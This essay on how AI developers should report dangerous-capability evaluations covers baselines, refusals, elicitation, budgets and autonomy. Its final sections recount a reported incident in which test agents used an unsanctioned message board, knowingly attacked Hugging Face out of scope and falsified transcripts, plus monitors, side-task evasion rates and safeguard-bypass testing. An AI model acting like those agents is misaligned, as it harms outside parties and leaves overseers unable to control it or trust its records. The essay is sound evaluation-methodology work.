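The Mythos 5.1 report has a section called "chemical and biological risks", but all the automated tests in it are about biology. The evidence on chemistry comes from experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model, and they disagreed sharply. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reader should therefore have less confidence in the conclusion about chemical risks than in the one about biological risks.

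Tests can also cover some stages of an attack better than others. Anthropic's automated tests for known weapons cover parts of acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus. Its threshold also includes deploying a weapon, and for that stage it relies on the judgement of experts who worked through whole scenarios. An untested stage matters more when a developer concludes that a model is not dangerous, because the model might have a dangerous ability at that stage. The gap matters little if the developer has already decided to treat the model as dangerous.

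The languages used in testing are easy to overlook. Anthropic notes that the model's output quality varies by language, but its chemical and biological section does not state which languages the tests used. This omission is probably minor for a capability claim, as long as the evaluators used a language in which the model is strong. It would be more serious for a safeguard claim, because a filter that works well in English may miss the same request in another language.

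A developer should also disclose tests that it has stopped running. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, and explained that recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. That decision is reasonable, and because Anthropic disclosed it, readers will not assume that it withheld bad scores.

### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

A rule-in threshold, the counterpart of a rule-out threshold, is a score above which evaluators conclude with high confidence that a dangerous capability is present. Many tests can support only one of the two thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates average 60%, and the evaluators believe the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks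 expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has this ability, so the evaluators would need to test further.

A hypothetical example shows why a low score on an easy test can be stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose that 98% of models with the dangerous ability would score at least 60%, and that half of the models without it would too. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that a model has the ability should lower that estimate to about 4% if it scores below 60%, but raise it to only about 66% if it scores 60% or higher. To establish the ability, evaluators need a test that models without it would rarely pass, which usually means a harder and more realistic one.

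Even the 4% is right only if the low score was a fair measure of the model. If the model refused many questions, was run with a poor harness or deliberately underperformed, the chance that a dangerous model would score low would be much higher than 2%, and the test would rule out little.

Evaluators should set thresholds before they see the results, because a developer about to release a product has an incentive to play down the importance of a high score. Under STREAM, a developer earns full credit only if it gives the score ranges, justifies them and states whether it set them before or after the test. It can strengthen the commitment by sending the ranges to an outside body in advance. If it learns something new, it may change its interpretation, but it should acknowledge the change.

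The commitment can cover several kinds of evidence. In another example by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer agrees to move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average expert on two or more tests, the model raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points, and most of an expert panel thinking the model needs stronger protection. A rule like this leaves room for judgement but still lets outsiders check whether the developer followed it.

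Rule-out thresholds have become harder to use as models have improved. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards. The company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. The change is understandable, since developers can no longer rule anything out with a test that every new model passes, but it leaves readers with less to check.

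The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Mythos 5.2 report's results from a planning exercise. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the model-assisted teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but says Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have crossed it. This objection is strong, because if 15 days is acceptable, a reader cannot tell whether 30 would be, or whether a feasibility score of 6 would have changed the decision.

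Anthropic could state in advance what would make it reconsider a conclusion, even one based on expert judgement. Its experts already rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare and crucial insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. For Mythos 5.1, the median rating from biology experts was 2. Anthropic could commit to reconsidering its conclusion if, say, two experts gave a 4.

The definition of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated definition of the novel-weapons threshold among its policy changes. A model report should therefore quote the exact definition it applied, so that readers can tell when two models were judged against different ones.

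### Choosing and describing a human baseline

The right people for a baseline depend on the claim. To test whether a model could replace a scarce specialist, evaluators should compare it with specialists. If evaluators want to show that a model lacks even basic laboratory knowledge, novices may be enough, as in the 60% example.

"Expert" is vague, so a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. In a fictional baseline by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 biologists average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions in their own specialism and 58.3% on questions about another subject. A model that scored 65% would beat the average participant but might still do worse than specialists answering questions in their own field.

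Readers also need to know what time, resources and incentives the participants had. The fictional biologists had eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. If experts are rushed or poorly paid, their scores may be too low, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The report should also mention any differences between the human test and the model's, such as a shorter set of questions.

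Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved modestly over the previous model, but not whether it was capable enough to raise concerns about misuse. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

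The repaired chart also has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini answered an easier, single-choice version. The comparison therefore favours the model. It is still more informative than no baseline, but it cannot show whether the model outperformed the virologists, or by how much.

Anthropic's 2026 reporting includes both a strong baseline and a weaker one. For the RNA test, the Mythos 5.1 report compares the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the test, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Anthropic set two thresholds for notable capability, the participants' 75th-percentile score and their best score. It also ran a longer version in which the model could study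 eight earlier attempts, and warned that those results were not comparable with the human scores because the participants had no such help.

The virology baseline has less detail. Anthropic gives the experts' average score, but not how many experts there were, what qualifications they had or how long they had to answer. It also calls the test "multiple-choice" without specifying whether the model had to find one correct answer or all of them. After the Gemini case, a reader would want to know whether the experts answered in the same format as the model.

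When a human baseline is impractical or no longer useful, for example because earlier models already far outperform experts, the developer needs another point of comparison. Anthropic had no human scores for a test of predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly, so it compared its results with those of a specialised protein model. A developer could also ask a panel of independent experts before the test what scores would concern them.

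The easiest substitute is an earlier AI model, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that a series of such comparisons can hide a dangerous absolute level. Anthropic's recent conclusions on novel weapons are exposed to this risk. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold partly because the model had not significantly improved on the weaknesses of Mythos 5. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses. Anthropic also tested each new model directly, but to the extent that its conclusions rest on comparison, they can be no more certain than its judgment about Mythos 5.

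## Describing the model tested, its setup and its budget

When evaluators compare a model with human experts or with an earlier model, the result holds only for the version and setup they used. A product name does not identify these. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, for example, as several snapshots (copies saved at different points in training), with different instructions, tools and limits. For each test, a report should give:

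- The exact version, with a label or date that other reports can also use.
- The reasoning setting, meaning whether and how much the model could reason before it answered or acted. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. The success rate was 22% with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on.
- The system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Without one, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models compared. With the near-final prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the figure was 99.53%, almost level with the best.
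- The harness and tools, including whether the model could run code or use the internet.
- The company that hosted the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosts may run the same model with different limits on input length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. It suggests checking a few early results against the developer's published scores.
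- The safeguards that were on, and what happened when one of them triggered. On most interfaces, when a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A hacking test of "Fable 5.1" would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, and Anthropic does not report one.

These details are easy to get wrong. The Mythos 5.1 report says that Anthropic ran all the tests in its risk-policy section on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores came from an earlier snapshot. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. In the section on harmful requests, the two product names refer to the same model with and without a system prompt. A careful reader can work most of this out, but a table with one row per test would be much clearer.

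### From an early snapshot to the released model

Outside evaluators often have to start before the model is finished. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before release, using an early snapshot. It also disclosed that its longer report on AI research at Anthropic calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early". Readers needed that label to tell that the two reports were about the same version.

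In seven weeks, further training may make the model more capable or teach it to refuse more requests. The developer may also rewrite the system prompt, add filters, connect new tools, change the default reasoning setting or compress the model to make it cheaper to run.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the model became more capable after the test, the old capability score is too low. A new filter doesn't change the model's underlying capability, but it makes old safeguard results obsolete. Results about behaviour probably go out of date most easily, because further training can unintentionally make a model more or less honest.

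The best remedy is to repeat at least some of the tests on the release version and publish both sets of scores. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across the snapshots before it. If there is no time to repeat the tests, the report should give the date of the snapshot and list the main changes since. Calling an early snapshot "representative", as Anthropic does for the one its biology experts used, is helpful only if the report explains how the company checked.

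### Refusals and helpful-only versions

A model that refuses a request worded one way may still be able to do the task. Someone might get past the refusal with a clever prompt, remove it with further training, or steal the model. A capability test therefore needs a version of the model with little or no refusal training, and with the external filters off.

Suppose our model passes 12 of 40 tasks, fails 18 and refuses 10. If the evaluators count refusals as failures, the score is 30%. If they drop the refused tasks, it is 12 out of 30, or 40%. If the model had attempted and passed all 10 refused tasks, it would have scored 22 out of 40, or 55%. A developer with a rule-out threshold of 50% therefore could not use this result to rule out the capability, even though both the 30% and 40% scores are below the threshold.

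The report should state how many samples were compromised by refusals, as OpenAI recommends, and explain how refusals affected the score. Excluding refused tasks from the score assumes that they were about as hard as the others. A model is most likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, which may also be the ones most relevant to the threat model.

Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, cites Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower because of its hacking safeguards although, according to the post, the tasks did not involve hacking.

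Some refusals are hard to spot because a model may give a vague or deliberately poor answer without saying it is refusing. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and used another Claude model to check them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The sample included partly trained, final and helpful-only snapshots, according to the passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, on the blog thezvi. This check takes few resources and other developers could copy it, though an AI grader may miss the subtlest cases.

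A helpful-only version solves most of the problem, but it may differ from the released model in other ways. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, and suspects that it had worse scientific judgement than the released model. This matters because Anthropic relied heavily on experts' observations of poor judgement to conclude that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic says that it readily observed similar weaknesses in the released model, and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. This is the right kind of disclosure because it lets readers see that the choice of version may have made the model look safer.

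### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test a model both without its safeguards and with them. The first result estimates how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. The second shows whether they work. Each combination of results calls for a different response:

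| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, perhaps even for anyone to download | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe to offer through a controlled service, if the developer protects the model from theft and retraining | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

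In a March 2025 review, few company reports gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI published both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta described some models as "without guardrails" even though they still refused requests. A report can avoid this ambiguity by giving the measured refusal rate of the model's helpful-only version.

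Bowen and colleagues tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to demonstrate the argument. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but rarely trigger refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. An AI grader judged whether the models complied.

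GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, ahead of Claude at 55% and Gemini at 45%. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally worrying if only their capability had been tested. Testing only compliance would have made o1 look much like Gemini, even though o1 knew far more chemistry and would be more dangerous if someone broke its safeguards.

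The demonstration supports publishing both results, but it is weak evidence about the four models. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon. With only 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% compliance is about two requests. The requests were also direct, so a low compliance rate says little about how well the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. The team classed a model as dangerous if it scored above 60%, a threshold that its later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, calls arbitrary. With a threshold of 80%, none of the four would have counted as dangerous.

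One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the safeguards still shows whether they are ready for the next, more capable model. That is a reason to run the test, though a missing safeguard result is a minor gap if the model is clearly harmless. Both results are essential if it has dangerous capabilities. Another objection is that creating a helpful-only version gives thieves something valuable to steal. Bowen and colleagues answer that strict security and access controls can manage this risk.

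Anthropic's 2026 report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes hacking results with safeguards off and on. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws, in a setup without some of the browser's defences. With safeguards on, outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a working end-to-end exploit from it alone. But the two groups of tests used different tasks, so readers cannot calculate how much the safeguards reduced the success rate. They could have done so if even a small set of identical tasks had been run with safeguards off and on.

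### Eliciting the model's best performance

Removing refusals is only the start of elicitation. A willing model can still fail because of a confusing prompt or a missing tool. Evaluators normally work through the following steps:

1. They give the model a competent harness, suitable tools and clear instructions, and try it on a few practice tasks.
2. They read the failed attempts and sort the causes. Some failures come from faults that are easy to fix, such as a broken tool, cut-off instructions, or a model that stops with most of its budget unused. Others seem to reflect real limits, such as a misunderstanding of a technical idea.
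3. They fix the simple faults, then try to overcome the apparent limits with better prompts, more reasoning, different tools or extra training. They record each change and its effect.
4. When further changes stop helping, they freeze the setup and run it on tasks they did not use for tuning.
5. They read the remaining failures, repeat any attempts that failed because of a fault, and report what caused the rest.

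Even a trivial change to the setup can raise a model's score. In ExploitBench, a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, a model can reach up to 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 milestones when allowed to stop on its own, and 12.61 when the harness prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early. Anthropic published both averages, which is good practice. But it also combined the two conditions in its headline figure of 222 full exploits in 410 runs, which hides how much of that success depended on the prompt.

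The most informative failures are those that persist after evaluators try to elicit better performance. Anthropic reports that better harnesses and prompts partly fixed Mythos 5.1's problems in biology, but that its lack of original ideas persisted despite sustained effort. This is much stronger evidence of a real limit than a single failed attempt, and it would be stronger still if the report described what the evaluators tried.

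A weak harness makes a capability score too low, because the model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Suppose a model finds a password on the first computer in a network and needs it 200 turns later on the third. If the harness discards the oldest text when the record grows too long, the model loses the password and fails after doing the hard part. Compaction, which condenses earlier text, could have preserved the password. It helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's simulated networks.

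Evaluators should not assume that attackers will have a worse harness than theirs. When experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that reapplied their attack whenever the model blocked it. Attackers could get the same kind of help from a coding agent. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, because customers use it too.

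Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators tune and test on the same tasks, so a report should describe how they split the tasks between tuning and testing.

### Budgets and lower bounds

The budget limits what a model can achieve, even with the best harness. A report should give each limit that applied, whether in tokens, turns, attempts, time or money, and how much the model actually used, because models with the same budget can use different amounts of it. On a test of diagnosing past engineering problems at Anthropic, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 with the same token budget. Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

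A small error in describing a budget can change how readers should interpret a result. Anthropic corrected its report on Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. A reader might reasonably attribute a low score to a tight token limit and expect the model to do better with more tokens, but that explanation doesn't apply if the budget was unlimited.

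AISI and the security company Irregular studied how larger token budgets affect results on hacking tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction to help them keep track of long runs. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models benefited more from the extra tokens than older ones.

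AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. Such an extrapolation is not very reliable, but it shows why a low score on a small budget cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

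These results come from hacking tests with modest samples. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks. Evaluators in other fields should therefore measure the effect of the budget themselves.

OpenAI cites a gain of "up to 59%" from a tenfold larger budget in a separate AISI test of simulated network attacks. This figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not specify whether it is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. For a model that started at 20%, a relative increase of 59% would give a score of about 32%, while an increase of 59 points would give 79%. "Up to" also means that this was the largest gain, not the typical one. A report should give the scores at each budget.

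An evaluator should call a capability score a lower bound in any of these cases:

- Performance was still improving at the largest budget, as in AISI's test of simulated network attacks.
- Many attempts ended because they hit a limit.
- Refusals or known faults in the harness remained.
- The tasks were too easy to find the model's limit.

In our example, the evaluators might report that the model solved "at least 30% of the tasks, using this harness and 10 million tokens per attempt". If the score had levelled off over the last few doublings of the token budget, they could be more confident that they had found the model's limit with that harness, though a better harness might still raise the score.

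In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities quickly. It reported that the tasks were too easy to provide one and that it would need more hard tasks. It still concluded, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

There can be good reasons to keep a budget small. AISI caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate an estimate. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness understate what models can do, but its results can be compared across models. Accepting that understatement is sensible when comparing models, but not when trying to rule out a capability.

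### Cost per success

The expected cost per success, which OpenAI recommends reporting, is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The formula works because, if each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. In this invented example, the same model attacks the same server with three different budgets:

| Maximum tokens per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
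|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 5% | $20 |
| 10 million | $3 | 20% | $15 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

The largest budget gives the best estimate of what the model can do in one attempt, but the middle budget is the cheapest way to break in. AISI and Irregular found the same general pattern in their hacking tests. The model rarely succeeds with a very small budget, and much of a very large budget is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. A report that gives results for only one budget could therefore overstate the cost of an attack.

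The expected cost is an average, so an attacker could easily pay more. With a 5% success rate, one success takes 20 attempts on average, but there is about a 36% chance that the first 20 will all fail.

Reports should also give token counts alongside costs, because prices change and differ by type of token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a budget of one million tokens could cost anywhere from $8 to $40.

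The assumption that attempts are independent often fails in practice. Suppose a model always breaks into 2 of 40 servers and never into the other 38, at $1 per attempt. The overall success rate is 5%, which gives an expected cost of $20 per success, but that figure is wrong for every server. Two of them cost $1 to break into, and repeated attempts on the rest will never work. Evaluators should therefore calculate the cost separately for each task where they have enough attempts. Real attempts can also affect one another. A defender may notice the first failure and block the next attack, or the attacker may learn from it and be more likely to succeed next time.

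## Stating how much the model could do on its own

A budget limits how long a model can work, but not what it may do in that time. Words such as "autonomous" and "supervised" are too vague to fill the gap that STREAM and OpenAI's list leave on approvals and hints. A model report should instead cover:

- The actions allowed, including which systems the model may act on. Access to a tool does not settle what the model may do with it. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access without telling them how they could use it, which it considers a possible cause of the unsanctioned actions that followed, according to OpenAI (2026).
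- Accounts and credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A model that starts with an administrator's account has much less to do than one that starts with an ordinary user's.
- Internet access, whether open, limited to certain sites or absent.
- The longest a run may last, in hours as well as tokens.
- Memory between runs. If the model can read notes from its first attempt, the second is not a fresh attempt, and the simple formula for cost per success no longer holds.
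- Hints and corrections from people, however small.
- Actions that need approval, and how often the approver refused.
- The number of agents, and whether they may communicate.
- Live supervision, meaning who or what watches the run and whether they can intervene.
- Stopping rules, including whether the model may give up on a task that seems impossible.

### The test, the model's actions and the product

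For each item, readers need to know what the evaluators permitted, what the model did, and what the released product allows, since these often differ. Evaluators can take what they permitted from their test plan, but they have to establish what the model did from the logs. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), the UK AI Security Institute's rules for submitting new tests, recommends but does not require that logs make an agent's decisions and actions easy to see.

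The product can usually run at a range of autonomy levels, because customers choose the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. A report should therefore give both the default setting and the most permissive one.

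A test that restricts a model more than the product does can make the model look safer than it is. For example, a model might delete no files it should have kept during a behaviour test only because a person had to approve every command and blocked two attempts to delete them. A customer who had turned approvals off would have lost those files.

The statement that a model could not complete an attack autonomously is not very reassuring unless the report also states how much help the model would have needed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval. The risks are similar, since anyone who wanted the money would give the approval.

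A test can also have fewer protections than the product. OpenAI built a test of whether a model will break into the surrounding computer systems while it works on hacking tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's own harness and system prompt. A result obtained without them would greatly overstate the risk from ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it would still be relevant to OpenAI's internal research, where models have run without these protections. The words "can fall" suggest a best case, so the typical reduction may be smaller.

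Sometimes a model uses less autonomy than it has. If it had internet access in all 40 runs but never used it, the evaluators can report that it did not need the internet for these tasks, though they have learned very little about how it would behave online.

### Counting human help

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two simple measures of how much an agent depends on people: the total number of human interventions on the tasks it completed, and the share of tasks it completed with at most *k* interventions each. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, 6 without help, 4 with one intervention each and 2 with five each. Its score is 15% with no help, 25% with at most one intervention per task and 30% with at most five, and the total is 14 interventions. Together, these figures are more informative than the 30% alone.

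The paper counts only approvals of actions that a security policy cannot clear automatically, and assumes the person always says yes. Evaluators could count hints the same way but should list them separately, because a hint, unlike an approval, may give the model an idea it didn't have.

Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives more help in each round, starting with approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The evaluators then assign an autonomy level based on the least help it needed to succeed. This is a good way to measure how much help a model needs, but it doesn't fit well with their view that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. An agent that passes alone would get the highest level even if its developer intended to sell a product that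 requires approval for every action.

### Scales of autonomy

Several scales published in 2025 and 2026 condense all this into one level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe one that they developed at ExxonMobil. They rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales, because a capable employee may still need a manager's approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from permission to take particular actions, and its levels run from A0 to A4. The scales disagree most in the upper middle:

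| Scale | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5, by the user's role) | The agent plans and acts, and consults the user about preferences and direction | The agent turns to the user only when blocked or before consequential actions |
| Zheng and colleagues (A1 to A5, by permission) | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other protections | Nobody approves individual actions, which may be irreversible |
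| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (A0 to A4, by independence) | The agent acts alone within set limits | The agent may also delegate to other agents |

The hypothetical agent from earlier, which may run any command on three closed-off computers and gets no help, would be roughly level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, A4 on Zheng and colleagues' scale, and A3 on the remaining scale. The names of levels can also confuse readers. On a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside several others, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the "consultant", at level 3. A report that gives a level should name the scale.

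A single level also leaves out most of the ten items. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised all day, which would make it highly autonomous but almost harmless. An agent at the same level with a company's passwords and an open internet connection would be much riskier. The level would not show whether either agent kept notes between runs or worked with 50 other agents.

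*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, first defines an "operating envelope" of permitted actions, accounts, tools, approvals, time limits and conditions for withdrawing permission. The level only summarises this envelope, and the framework states that the level is not a capability score or a measure of risk. Model reports could follow this example by using levels to summarise a full description.

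### Why a time horizon is not a permission

A time horizon measures a model's ability, but readers may also mistake it for a measure of autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate, often 50%. A model with a five-hour time horizon might not be allowed to send an email, and so have less autonomy than a much weaker model left to run unattended for a month.

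A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model would probably have worked for much less than five hours on a task of that length.

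Anthropic contrasts the five-hour figure with the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns, which lasted at least about 42 minutes, and suggests that people give models less freedom than they can handle. It cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. The five-hour figure is how long the task would take a person, which weakens the comparison. If a model works seven times as fast, it would finish the same task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic's other evidence is better, particularly that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out.

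A 50% time horizon is also a poor guide to what people can safely delegate. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A report should present the time horizon with the capability results and describe the model's permissions separately.

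### Intended and actual limits: the July 2026 incident

Feng and colleagues think that full autonomy may be justifiable in a closed environment, where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. That justification depends on the environment staying closed. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone on an assigned program, without internet access.

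METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in the assigned program, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

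METR concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Treating any success that depended on the group as the work of one agent would overstate what one agent can do. If OpenAI had reported only the intended limits, readers would have believed that each result came from one isolated agent.

Reporting only what happened would also mislead readers. An evaluator might give hundreds of agents internet access and let them cooperate, to imitate a well-funded attacker. Their activity could look much like that of agents that had exceeded their permissions, even though they had stayed within them. Readers need to know both the intended and the actual limits to tell whether a finding is about ability or behaviour.

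The incident also shows why a report should describe supervision and stopping rules precisely. Listing only "security monitoring" would have been accurate but of little use. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they did not run on this test. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a different tool had raised an alert on June 27, during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the attack began in July, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

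OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outsider could check a company's conduct against a rule like that. The agents also had no good way to give up on a task. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains its models to identify broken tasks and stop.

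METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler falsification. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved. Evaluators should therefore explain how they know what a model did and how complete their records are.

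METR discloses the limits of its investigation. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a start date of July 7, but that is when the period METR mostly examined began. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, so the public evidence on those comes mainly from OpenAI. METR also discloses that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

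### Disclosing a containment failure

A model can breach containment without trying to escape. The security company Irregular ran hacking exercises in which it told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. OpenAI's account suggests that the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. The incident is evidence of a careless setup and of the model's hacking ability, but it is much weaker evidence of willingness to break rules than the Hugging Face attack, where agents recognised that they were out of scope.

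A report should state the intended limit, what happened, and whether the model broke the limit or the evaluators failed to set it up. It should give the dates the problem began, was found and ended, the outside parties affected, and the scores the evaluators corrected or discarded. It can leave out the technique, because readers can interpret a score without it.

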